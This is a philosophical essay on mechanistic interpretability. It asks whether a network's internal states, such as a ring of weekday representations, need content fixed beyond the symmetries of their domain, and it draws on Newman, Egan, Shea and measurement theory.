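# Whether content fixed only up to the symmetries of its domain is enough for mechanistic explanation of neural networks

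## Symmetric domains and what a mechanistic explanation says about content

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Researchers usually assign content to the network's internal states, so that one state stands for Monday and another for Tuesday. Part of the evidence for such assignments is often that the states have the same structure as the things they are taken to stand for. Suppose that a network has seven internal states that form a ring. The days of the week also form a ring, since Monday follows Sunday, so the states match the week. But the match doesn't determine which state stands for Monday, because shifting every day by one state gives an equally good match. How much this matters depends on what one expects of an explanation and where one thinks content comes from.

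### States and their contents

A neural network computes in layers of units. On any given input, each unit takes a numerical value, called its activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a chain of functions, each of which turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. The activations of a layer with a hundred units can be pictured as a point in a hundred-dimensional space, called the activation space. An embedding is the point that a language model assigns to a word or piece of a word in the input, normally by looking it up in a table. The output layer turns the last activations into a probability for every possible answer. The seven "internal states" of the example are seven points in an activation space. When such points lie around a circle in the order of a cyclic concept, they form a circular feature. Researchers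 have found circular features for weekdays and months in language models.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is an algorithm that approximates the network's behaviour and tracks its internal computation. The "where" is a mapping from the network's activations to the values in the algorithm. For example, a network might be asked which day comes three days after Monday. The algorithm might find the day, find the number, and move that many steps round the week. The mapping then takes the activations of some group of neurons to one of seven values, and someone has to name those values.

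Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat explanations of this kind as causal. A causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to the output and what would have happened if an internal state had been different. Experimenters test it by intervention, replacing some activations with those a different input would have produced, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

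According to one family of theories, the names beside the values come from shared structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a way of assigning internal states to external things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. A structural representation is one whose content depends at least partly on such a correspondence. The standard example is the system of place cells in the rat hippocampus, a brain region. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain spot, and cells for adjacent spots tend to be active together, so the connections among the cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings.

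The target domain is the set of things that the internal states represent, together with the relations among those things. A reading assigns members of the target domain to the internal states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a related but stricter definition, in which a function maps a network's activations to a simplified image of the world and must belong to a class of simple functions, such as the linear functions. Theorists rarely think that a correspondence is enough for representation. Williams argues that the system must also exploit the correspondence, meaning that the system uses it and that it helps to explain why the system succeeds at its task.

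Anybody can find the right state for Monday by typing "Monday" and looking, but this uses the embedding table and not the ring. The embedding table is an interface, which is a part of the system that ties internal states to things outside it. Other interfaces include output layers, sensors and motors. A state that gets its content from an interface, independently of structure, is an anchor. People can disagree about whether anchors belong to the explanation, and about whether a table of word pieces ties anything to Mondays as opposed to the word "Monday". Structure alone fixes less content than structure with anchors, and one can calculate exactly how much it leaves open.

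### Counting the readings

An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves all the relations in question. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs have never met. A drawing of four dots on a circle, with neighbouring dots joined by lines, has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

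An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. Shifting every day of the week forward by one is an automorphism because it preserves which day follows which. For example, "Tuesday follows Monday" becomes "Wednesday follows Tuesday", which is also true. Leaving every day where it is is also an automorphism. Undoing an automorphism gives an automorphism, and so does performing two in a row. As Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, the automorphisms of a structure therefore form what mathematicians call a group.

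Now let f be a reading that is an isomorphism from the internal states, with their relation R, onto the target domain, with its relation S. Let s be an automorphism of the target domain. For any two states a and b:

1. R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds, because f is an isomorphism.
2. S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when S(s(f(a)), s(f(b))) holds, because s is an automorphism.
3. So R(a, b) holds exactly when S(s(f(a)), s(f(b))) holds, and since f and s are both one-to-one and onto, s after f is an isomorphism too.

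The same argument works for relations among three or more things. Conversely, any other isomorphism g from the states onto the domain is f followed by an automorphism, because undoing f and then applying g maps the domain onto itself and preserves S. Since different automorphisms yield different readings, the number of equally good readings equals the number of automorphisms of the target domain.

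Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove the corresponding fact for a procedure used to compare brains, observers and models. The procedure looks for the item-by-item match between two systems that best fits the dissimilarities among the items within each. Applying an automorphism before the match leaves the score unchanged, so the procedure can identify the match at best up to an orbit, however large the sample and however good the search. Nine hues equally spaced round a colour circle have at least 18 automorphisms, and twelve tones equally spaced within an octave have 24.

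An orbit is the set of items that the automorphisms can turn into one another. *Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction with Subgraph Sketching* (2022) describes two points of a network diagram that share an orbit as having the same structural role. It also cautions that two pairs of points may not be interchangeable even when each point in one pair is interchangeable with its counterpart in the other. For example, any day of the week can take the place of any other, but Monday and Tuesday together can't take the place of Monday and Thursday, because the gaps differ. So even if a ring of states doesn't determine which weekday any state represents, it may still determine that one state is three days after another.

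### The week and the year

How many automorphisms has the week? There is no single answer, because "the week" does not yet name a structure. It names seven things, and one still has to say which relations among them count. The figures for four choices are these:

| Relations that count | Week | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Which item follows which | 7 | 12 |
| Which items are neighbours, in either direction | 14 | 24 |
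| Addition modulo 7 or modulo 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Only whether two differences are equal | 42 | 48 |

If an assignment of days to positions must preserve which day follows which, then choosing one of the seven positions for Monday fixes the rest. If it must preserve only which days are adjacent, the order can also be reversed, which gives fourteen possible assignments.

Addition modulo 7 means adding and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so that 5 + 4 gives 2. This is a structure on the numbers 0 to 6, and it applies to weekdays only after someone has numbered them. An automorphism of this structure is a one-to-one mapping s of the numbers onto themselves that satisfies s(x + y) = s(x) + s(y). It follows that s(0) = 0 and that the value u of s(1) determines all the others, since s(2) = u + u and so on, which gives s(x) = ux. This mapping is one-to-one only if u shares no factor greater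 than 1 with the modulus, which allows the multipliers 1 to 6 for modulus 7 and the multipliers 1, 5, 7 and 11 for modulus 12. *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure* (Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall, 2023) mentions addition modulo 5, which has four automorphisms by the same rule.

The loosest of the four structures records only whether the step from one day to a second is as large as the step from a third to a fourth. Its automorphisms have the form s(x) = ux + v, a multiplication followed by a shift. The week has 42 of them, from six multipliers and seven shifts, and the year has 48, from four multipliers and twelve shifts. In the week, for example, doubling sends Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday to Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, and equal steps stay equal.

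A given state has seven candidate days whether there are 7, 14 or 42 readings, because the orbit of Monday is the whole week in each case. But the larger sets of readings have less in common. With 7, all the readings give the same number of days between two states and the same direction. With 14, they give the same distance but differ on the direction. With 42, a reading can send any two different days to any two different days (7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs), so the readings differ even on which states are neighbours. The year is more restricted, because multiplication can turn a gap of one month into a gap of 5, 7 or 11, but never into a gap of two.

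The symmetries of addition on the days of the week fix 0 and can map any of the other six numbers to any other. On the months of the year, they fix both 0 and 6, and the remaining numbers fall into the orbits {1, 5, 7, 11}, {2, 10}, {3, 9} and {4, 8}. A network with exactly this twelve-month structure and no anchors would have two states with definite content and ten without.

The totals can mislead as a measure of how much structure a domain has. Barrett and colleagues quote the philosopher John Earman's rule that symmetries become narrower as structure becomes richer, but they show that a bare count can give the wrong ranking. Two objects with no relations between them have two automorphisms and addition modulo 5 has four, so by count the two objects would have more structure. For structures on the same set of items, they argue, we should instead check whether all the automorphisms of one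 are also automorphisms of the other. The week's structures with 7, 14 and 42 automorphisms can be ranked this way, because every shift preserves neighbours and every mapping that preserves neighbours preserves equal differences. Addition, with 6 automorphisms, does not fit into this order, because multiplying by three preserves addition but not succession, while a shift by one preserves succession but not addition. Only the identity preserves both, so if both counted as part of the domain's structure, exactly one reading would remain.

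Small additions can have the same effect. Marking two neighbouring days as the weekend reduces the seven shifts to one, the identity. If the direction of the week is ignored, there is also a reflection, which swaps Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday, and Tuesday with Thursday, and leaves Wednesday fixed.

Isaac (2019) states in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until someone stipulates which relations the mapping should preserve. The whole numbers and the fractions match one-to-one as bare sets, but not as ordered sets, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. For a network, the choice of relations should not be arbitrary. If Williams is right that a correspondence must be exploited, the relations that count are the ones on which the network's success depends. Direction matters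 for a network that answers "three days after Monday", because reversing the week would make its answers wrong, but not for one that only judges whether two days are adjacent. How many readings fit is therefore partly an empirical question about the network's computation.

### Newman's objection and a narrower freedom

An older worry about structure is much more destructive. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. If all we can claim is that some relation gives the world the structure W, the claim is true of any collection with the right number of members, because we can always define a suitable relation by listing the pairs it holds between. For example, seven coins in a drawer have the structure of a week if we number them and define "follows" so that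 coin 2 follows coin 1, and so on, with coin 1 following coin 7. We could therefore discover only how many things there are. Newman concluded that we must know directly which relation generates the structure, and suggested something like nearness in space and time for the physical world.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. If researchers may use any mapping at all between activations and the values in an algorithm, then under mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm. They also applied the standard intervention test to language models with random, untrained weights, on a task those models cannot do, and obtained a perfect score by using flexible enough mappings.

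Automorphisms leave far less freedom than Newman's argument does. Seven states can be paired with seven days in 5,040 ways. If we may choose the relation among the states afterwards, each of these pairings is an isomorphism for some choice. If we fix the relation beforehand, say as the order in which the states lie round the ring, only 7 of them are isomorphisms. Newman's freedom also extends to the domain itself, since the same states could stand for the coins in the drawer, or for any other seven things in any arrangement. Anyone who worries about automorphisms has already granted that the states stand for days of the week, and questions only which state stands for which day.

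*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* makes a related distinction between two ways of understanding Newman. On the first, structural knowledge amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, it is knowledge of how the objects are related without knowledge of which object is which, and that is far from trivial. The puzzle about Monday is of the second kind, but it assumes that the domain is the week. A ring of seven fits the letter names of the musical notes, A to G, equally well, so something other than the ring, such as the task or the training data, has to make the week the domain.

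The usual responses to Newman's problem still leave the smaller freedom to relabel a domain by its symmetries. One response is to allow only simple mappings, especially linear ones. But if the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, a shift by one day is a rotation, which is linear, so the shifted reading is as simple as the original. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a contrived mapping can satisfy the definition of implementation. They argue that such a mapping will explain badly because it offers no guide to untried inputs. But a reading shifted by one day predicts what the network will do with "three days later" exactly as well as the original does, as long as the names of the input and output days shift with it.

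Ambiguity that comes from a domain's symmetries is different from the freedom to rotate the axes of activation space or rescale neurons. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) points out that such rescaling can change the inner activations completely without changing the network's function. This freedom is in how one writes the states down, and it would exist even if the target domain had no symmetry.

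### Four views of the freedom that remains

"Content up to symmetry" is what all the equally good readings agree on: the orbit in which a state's content lies and the state's relations to the other states. For a ring of weekdays with direction, this includes the full order and spacing of the states but not which of them is Monday. Positions differ on whether a mechanistic explanation needs more content than this, and on whether there is any more to be found.

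On one view, the freedom is harmless because a mechanistic explanation does not require the content to be fixed any further. If an experimenter moves the internal state one place round the ring and the answer moves by one day, they have identified the cause and predicted the effect without saying which day the state represents. Someone who holds this view can stay neutral on whether the states have finer content, since the explanation would not depend on it.

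Others will take the same freedom as proof that content is missing. People want to say that the network answered "Thursday" because it represented Monday and added three, and that it made a mistake if it represented Tuesday instead. Structure alone cannot justify such statements, even when the network uses that structure, because every equally good reading preserves the relations the network uses. So an account of content based only on structure is not enough for the explanation.

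Those who think contact with the world removes the freedom accept this diagnosis. Real networks have interfaces, such as an embedding table or a sensor, that may anchor one or more states. Structure then fixes the rest, though the number of anchors needed depends on the symmetry group. Geiger and colleagues similarly assume that inputs and outputs already have content and ask only how the states in between acquire theirs. They set aside how the inputs and outputs acquired their content, but much of the case for anchoring depends on the answer.

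According to the last view, a state on the ring has no content beyond its position relative to the other states. It has no true weekday, just as a circle has no true starting point. So, on this view, an explanation is not faulty for leaving the weekday out. The view that the freedom is harmless also sees no problem for explanation, but this view makes a stronger claim, and facts about a system's inputs and outputs could count against it but not against the other view. It looks most plausible when the inputs and outputs have the same symmetry as the internal states, and least plausible when the output layer prints the word "Monday".

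## The view that content up to symmetry is all an explanation needs

The main argument for treating the remaining freedom as harmless is that renaming the days throughout the network changes none of our predictions about its behaviour.

### Renaming everything at once

Suppose a network answers questions such as "Which day is three days after Monday?" It has seven input states for the day, seven internal states in a ring and seven output states, with each group numbered from 0 to 6. Ordinarily, we would read state 0 as Monday in all three groups, state 1 as Tuesday, and so on. Given input state 0 and the number three, we calculate that three days after Monday is Thursday, so we predict output state 3. If we instead shift every name forward by one day in all three groups, state 0 is Tuesday and state 3 is Friday. Three days after Tuesday is Friday, so we still predict output state 3.

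This works for any shift and any starting day. Let i be the reading of the input states, o the reading of the output states, A the operation "three days later", and s a shift of the week.

1. On the original reading, the predicted output for input state x is o⁻¹(A(i(x))). We translate the input into a day, move on three days, and translate the result back into an output state.
2. If we apply s to both readings, the predicted output becomes o⁻¹(s⁻¹(A(s(i(x))))).
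3. Shifting a day and then moving on three days gives the same result as moving on three days and then shifting, so A(s(d)) = s(A(d)) for every day d.
4. So s⁻¹ and s cancel, and the predicted output is o⁻¹(A(i(x))) again.

Interventions work the same way, with the reading of the internal states in place of i. Suppose an experimenter supplies input state 0 but replaces the internal state with state 2. On the ordinary reading, state 2 is Wednesday, and three days later is Saturday, which is output state 5. On the shifted reading, state 2 is Thursday, and three days later is Sunday, which is also output state 5. Claims about what the network would have done with untried inputs come from the same formulas, so they are also the same on both readings.

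Step 3 holds only because s is a symmetry of the algorithm. If we swapped the names of Monday and Tuesday and left the other days alone, we would call state 0 Tuesday, calculate Friday, and wrongly predict output state 4. Reversing the week works only if we also reverse the numbers, so that "three days later" becomes "three days earlier". So the argument does not justify arbitrary renaming, and whether a particular renaming is harmless depends on what the network computes.

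Getting from equal predictions to the conclusion requires a premise about explanation. On the causal account that Geiger and colleagues defend, an explanation identifies what makes a difference to the output. If two readings agree about what difference every intervention would make, choosing between them adds nothing to the explanation. Neither reading can be simpler or more general, because a shift leaves the algorithm exactly as it was. This answers the objection that two theories with the same predictions can still differ in how well they explain, for example because one is simpler. Anyone who prefers the ordinary reading has to appeal to something outside the algorithm, such as the fact that input state 0 is the word "Monday".

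The conclusion is only that the explanation doesn't use the finer content. According to Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Quine and Davidson started from a similar relabelling of the things that words refer to and drew the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about what a term designates.

### The comparison with temperature

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that different but equally good ways of assigning meanings and beliefs to a person need not disagree about anything. He compared them to temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but having two numbers doesn't make the freezing point indeterminate. He made the same point about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options relative to each other, then −17, −2 and 13 represent it equally well, because the gaps between the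 options are still equal.

Measurement theory makes the comparison exact. Rizza (2025) describes the programme of Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, in which a scale maps the things measured into a structure of numbers while preserving the relations among those things. A transformation from one scale to another is an automorphism of that structure. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The 42 relabellings of the week that preserve only equal differences have the same form.

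This gives a test for which statements are about temperature and which are about the scale. "20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 degrees" fails the test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "The rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20" passes, because the rises in Fahrenheit are 36 and 18. By the same test, "this state is three days after that one" is about the network, and "this state is Monday" is about our labels.

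I think the comparison with temperature scales helps only someone who already treats the names of the days as labels for positions. "It is 30 degrees" is informative only if the listener knows the scale, which is defined by a convention that ties its numbers to physical conditions such as freezing water. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree because each has its own convention. If "Tuesday" in the shifted reading is just a label for state 0, the two readings agree in the same way. But if "Tuesday" has its ordinary meaning, they disagree about what state 0 represents, just as "the water is at 0 °C" disagrees with "the water is at 1 °C".

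Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, raises a related doubt about applying the comparison to beliefs. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to ascribe to someone, and it is unclear what would count as a change of scale for beliefs. For the ring of weekdays, however, a change of scale is a shift of all the names. Whether we are as free to shift them as we are to switch to Fahrenheit depends on what we are trying to explain.

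### Egan on functions and glosses

The philosopher Frances Egan gives everyday content an even smaller role. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she starts from theories that scientists use. In David Marr's theory of early vision, a mechanism takes the light intensity at each point in an image and computes how fast the intensity changes across the image, a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to find the movement it needs. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

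Egan says that such a theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. Marr's mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of a system for hearing, or if light behaved differently. She calls the numbers or vectors that the mechanism's states stand for their mathematical content, and she thinks this content is essential to the explanation. She calls edges, hands and targets cognitive content. They belong to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand.

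*A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan 2020) explains this with a device that adds. One mapping, the realization function, groups the device's physical states into the states that matter for its operation. Another, the interpretation function, assigns numbers to those states. Going into the states for 2 and 3 causes the device to go into the state for 5. The "theory proper" contains the function, the algorithm, the physical structures and an ecological component, which is a set of facts about the normal environment. In Marr's case, one such fact is that sharp changes in intensity often mark real boundaries in the scene. These facts explain why computing the function helps the animal to see, and Egan argues that the theory proper can therefore account for success and occasional failure without cognitive content.

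Egan illustrates the point with two imaginary mechanisms, Visua and Twin Visua, which are physically identical but live on different planets. Visua's states vary with the edges of objects. Light behaves differently on the other planet, where Twin Visua's states vary with shadows, which helps its owner see there. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. But readers would need an appendix to recover what they wanted to know about their own planet. She concludes that we choose such contents to suit an audience and its questions, while the theory of the mechanism stays the same.

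Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends this view to everyday talk about beliefs and to perception. She summarises the view in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, saying that no special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about, that a state could have had different content or none, and that we always attribute content for some practical purpose. She also discusses a frog that snaps at flies. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that its internal state means "fly", while someone who studies how it catches prey may prefer "small dark moving thing". She holds that the internal states and their causal roles are real, so she isn't saying that representations are a fiction.

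On Egan's account, the operation on the ring is part of the theory and the days of the week are part of the gloss. This goes further than the invariance argument, which keeps the week as the target domain and leaves open only which state stands for which day. But Egan's account also requires more than the invariance argument in one respect. If mathematical content is essential, it should matter which state stands for which number, and structure may not determine that either.

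Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, presses this problem with a simple electrical gate. The gate has two inputs and one output, each at high or low voltage, and the output is high if at least one input is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR, but if low means "true", it computes AND, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir then connects the gate to pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's gripping surface. OR explains how the arm moves if high voltage goes with pressure, and AND explains it if low voltage does. Since the gate is the same in both cases, Shagrir argues that something outside it must determine which function it computes, and he proposes the everyday content that Egan wants to leave in the gloss.

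*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares the problem to one in mathematics, where an automorphism of the complex numbers exchanges the two square roots of −1. It treats both as cases where structure alone seems unable to separate things we want to distinguish. But swapping true and false in the gate turns AND into OR, whereas shifting the week in the weekday network leaves "three days later" unchanged. The swap therefore changes which function we say the gate computes, so the invariance argument does not apply to it directly. Whether a relabelling preserves the function in a trained network has to be checked case by case.

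There are two ways to defend the view against Shagrir's gate. Curtis-Trudel argues that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and that this is enough for computational explanation. We would then choose and state a labelling scheme, as we do with temperature scales. The other way is to leave truth values out of the theory. Shagrir counts Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, among the philosophers who deny that the interpretation function is part of a computational theory. We could then describe the gate only by its pattern of high and low voltages, which is the same under both interpretations. Shagrir replies that mathematical content then becomes a gloss as well. This is a serious problem for Egan, who calls mathematical content essential, but not for someone who holds only that content up to symmetry is enough.

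Mechanists make a different demand. According to Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), they hold that a model explains an ability only to the extent that its variables correspond to components of the mechanism and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among those components. Egan thinks a function can explain even before anyone knows which components realize it. The invariance argument doesn't depend on who is right. A shift renames a variable's values without changing which neurons carry the variable or how they affect other neurons, so the shifted reading meets the mechanists' demand if the original does.

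Another objection is that scientists need content to find the internal states. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with something such as a cue or a feature of the stimulus, then revise both the signal and its supposed content as they go. They see no good reason to leave such an important part of the science out of the theory. Responding to a similar complaint, Egan says that the ability a theorist sets out to explain is described in terms of content, but that the explanation need not be.

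I find Mace and Roskies convincing about how research works, but their objection does little to help us choose between symmetric readings. A researcher might find the weekday ring by feeding in the names of the days and sorting the activations by name. If every label were shifted by one day, they would find the same ring in the same place.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for content to be explanatory and argues that some research meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition. He thinks the investigators distinguish states partly by content, and that the system's own encoding and decoding determine that content. On his criterion, content is essential only if changing it would affect what the system does with respect to the ability in question, or how the system does it. Even if he is right about faces, shifting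 all the names in the weekday network changes neither of these things, so content could be explanatory there without the choice among shifted readings being explanatory.

### Symmetry in physics

Physicists and philosophers of physics often treat models that differ only by a symmetry as descriptions of one situation. For example, moving every particle in a model of particles in empty space one metre to the left leaves all the distances the same, and many philosophers would say that the original and shifted models describe the same possible world. Gomes (2024), in *Representational conventions and invariant structure*, calls the general position Sophistication. On this view, we can keep both models as long as we don't take the difference between them to be a difference in the world.

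Another argument for this view is parsimony. Barrett and colleagues describe a tradition of preferring, among theories with the same empirical content, the one that attributes less structure to the world. In one precise sense they give, a structure already contains a further feature if every automorphism of the structure leaves that feature unchanged. A directed week in this sense contains the relation "three days after" but not the property of being Monday. If the ring explains everything the network does, adding a fact about which state is Monday looks like adding an absolute position in space.

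But Gomes also describes problems that Sophistication leaves open. Knowing that models connected by a symmetry are equivalent does not give us a usable way to describe the situation they share, and there may be far too many symmetries to try one by one. With only seven states, we can describe that situation by listing the relations among them. Comparing different situations is harder. To say that the Earth could have been closer to the Sun, we need some way to match places in one possible world with places in another. Gomes proposes conventions that pick things out by chosen physical relations.

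The same need arises when we compare two separately trained networks. Each may have a weekday ring, but the rings alone don't determine which state in one corresponds to a given state in the other. "The state that the word 'Monday' produces" would be a convention of the kind Gomes has in mind, and it works because it refers to something outside the ring.

Physicists also don't treat every symmetry as a mere difference in description. Gomes cites an argument by Gordon Belot about spacetimes that become flat far away from all matter. Some transformations preserve the conditions at these great distances but do not fade out there, and they are generally agreed to connect different physical possibilities. Galileo's ship is a more familiar example. Experiments in a closed cabin come out the same whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily, but the ship's motion relative to the shore is a real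 difference. Moving the ship and the shore together would not change how they are related. A ring inside a network is more like the cabin than the whole universe, because the ring can be related in different ways to the network's inputs and outputs.

### Holding the inputs and outputs fixed

The invariance argument depends on renaming inputs and outputs along with internal states. But we usually want to know why someone who types "Monday" and "three" gets "Thursday", and we are not free to rename those words. Suppose we keep the ordinary names for inputs and outputs and shift only the internal ones by one day. The word "Monday" then produces an internal state we call Tuesday. The network moves three places to the state we call Friday, and the output layer prints "Thursday".

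This description still predicts the right answer if we add that the input step moves the day forward by one and the output step moves it back. Without those additions, we would wrongly expect "Friday". When the input and output are fixed, we therefore have a reason to prefer the ordinary reading, which needs no such additions. But that reason is convenience, because both descriptions match every intervention once each includes its own account of the input and output steps.

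An advocate of the invariance view can go further and drop the internal names. Typing "Monday" puts the network in state 0, the number three moves it to state 3, and state 3 makes the output layer print "Thursday". This chain of causes explains the answer, and an experimenter can use it to predict what will happen after replacing one internal state with another. The input and output words are definite, and the internal states need no content of their own. Egan's ecological component plays the same role for vision, supplying facts about how states vary with the environment without adding that the states represent it.

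I think this reply succeeds, but the complete explanation is no longer symmetric, because it includes the fact that "Monday" leads to state 0 and not to state 1. Given such causal facts about the network's inputs and outputs, we still need no further fact about what the internal states represent. Someone may answer that being produced by "Monday" and leading to the right answers is exactly what it takes for state 0 to represent Monday. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the causes in the network amount to content.

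The disagreement matters when a network makes mistakes. Suppose that every answer is one day late, so the network answers "Friday" when asked for three days after Monday. An experimenter finds that "Monday" produces state 0, that the number three moves the network to state 3, and that state 3 prints "Friday". The relations within the ring show that the network counted correctly, so the fault must be in the input step or the output layer. If an internal state represents the word that produces it, state 3 represents Thursday and the output layer is at fault. If it represents the word the network prints from it, state 3 represents Friday, state 0 represents Tuesday, and the input step wrongly encoded Monday as Tuesday.

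No intervention can decide between these diagnoses, because they predict the same result for every intervention. They also imply the same repairs, since an engineer can correct all the answers by shifting either the input table or the output layer by one place. On the invariance view, there is nothing else to find out about the fault. Those who think the network must have either misread the question or misprinted the answer want content to do more than guide predictions and repairs.

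## The view that the remaining freedom shows content is missing

These critics want content to explain success and failure. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of a man who misses a train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. If he was wrong by fifteen minutes, that also explains why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train left. Shea considers this a central pattern in representational explanation, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. The pattern works only if the belief is about a definite time. A belief that it was some time or other would have been true all morning and would not explain why he missed the train. So Shea requires any theory of content to make contents definite enough to explain the successes and failures they are meant to explain.

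Explanations of neural networks often appeal to features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that such explanations appeal to representations, because a feature pairs something inside the network (the vehicle) with an external condition that matters for a task (the content). In the weekday ring, the seven states are the vehicles and the days are the contents. Those who find the remaining freedom harmless think the vehicles and their relations are enough. Critics answer that vehicles alone explain why the network printed a certain word, but not why printing it counted as getting the day right.

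### Shea's account of content

Shea ties content to task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and despite disturbances, and there must be a reason why the system produces it. Natural selection may have favoured the outcome, the system may have learned it from feedback, it may have helped an organism survive, or someone may have designed the system to produce it. Shea's example is a machine that moves along a line towards a power source. It reaches the source from many starting points, even if someone pushes it back on the way, and recharging there has kept it running. If noise in the register that tracks its position makes it stop somewhere else, the machine has failed because the register misrepresented its position.

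Internal states can help with a task by correlating with something, as when a state tends to occur on Mondays, or through a structural correspondence. In the second case, Shea calls the relation between the states V and the matching relation between things in the world H. The requirement that the system must exploit the match, which *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) also defends, becomes three conditions in Shea's book:

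1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to V.
2. H and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions.
3. The correspondence directly explains, through the algorithm that the states carry out, how the system performs those functions.

When all three conditions are met, the fact that V holds between two states represents that H holds between the corresponding things. Shea's main example is the rat's place cells. Before the rat sets off, these cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and the rat takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest. Its processing is therefore sensitive to which cells activate each other, and the corresponding relation, closeness between places, matters for getting to food.

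In a ring of weekdays, V is "one place further round" and H is "the next day". If we shift the day assigned to every state by one, the processing is still sensitive to the same things and the same seven days still matter to the task. So the correspondence between V and H does not settle which day a state stands for, however thoroughly the network exploits it.

Shea thinks that correlation, rather than structure alone, determines which place a rat's place cell represents, because the cell fires when the rat is there and the rat relies on this to act appropriately. The links between cells represent which places are near each other. Structure can also give a single state its content once other states have theirs. Shea thinks a cell with links to the other place cells but no response of its own to any place would still represent a place, much as an unlabelled point on a map refers to a place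 because of its position relative to the rest of the map.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains why structure alone does not single out one matching. In the example, children and their parents sit in a circle in a music class. Matching each child with their own parent preserves the relation of sitting to someone's left, but so does matching each child with the parent one place further round. Parenthood, which has nothing to do with the seating, singles out the first matching.

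The honeybee's dance is a natural example of the same symmetry. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the direction of nectar relative to the sun, and turning the dance by ten degrees turns the direction by ten degrees. A code that shifted every direction by ten degrees would preserve this relation equally well. The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats isomorphism as the basic representing relation, but Shea argues that it depends on a more basic one. Dances helped bees survive because there was nectar in the direction the watching bees flew, and this fact picks out one isomorphism from the many.

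Other philosophers compare representations with maps. William Ramsey asks what job an internal state must do to count as a representation. Paweł Gładziejewski answers, in *Explaining mental phenomena with internal representations. A mechanistic perspective*, that it must resemble its target in structure, guide action, be usable when the target is absent, and allow the system to detect errors. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, points out that this addresses the "status question" of why something is a representation, not the "content question" of why it represents one thing rather than another. A weekday ring could meet the first three conditions on any of its seven readings, but error detection is more demanding. We conclude that a map is wrong when following it repeatedly fails, but repeated failures with a ring show that the ring is wrong only if its states stood for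 particular days.

### The argument from error

Imagine a device with a ring of seven states that moves on by one state every midnight. An output layer prints a day for each state, and the user relies on it to keep appointments. In the ordinary device, state 0 occurs on Mondays and makes the output layer print "Monday", state 1 does the same for Tuesday, and so on. Three variants differ from it by one place, in the same way on every day of the week:

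| Device | State on Mondays | Day printed for that state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | Monday |
| Doubly shifted | 1 | Monday |
| Misprinting | 0 | Tuesday |
| Fast | 1 | Tuesday |

The doubly shifted device is right every day because its two shifts cancel out. The misprinting device is wrong, and the natural diagnosis is that its state was correct and the output layer caused the error. Shea allows for such failures, in which an organism represents everything correctly but something goes wrong when it acts. The fast device also prints "Tuesday" on Mondays, but the natural diagnosis is that its state is wrong, as in a clock that is an hour fast.

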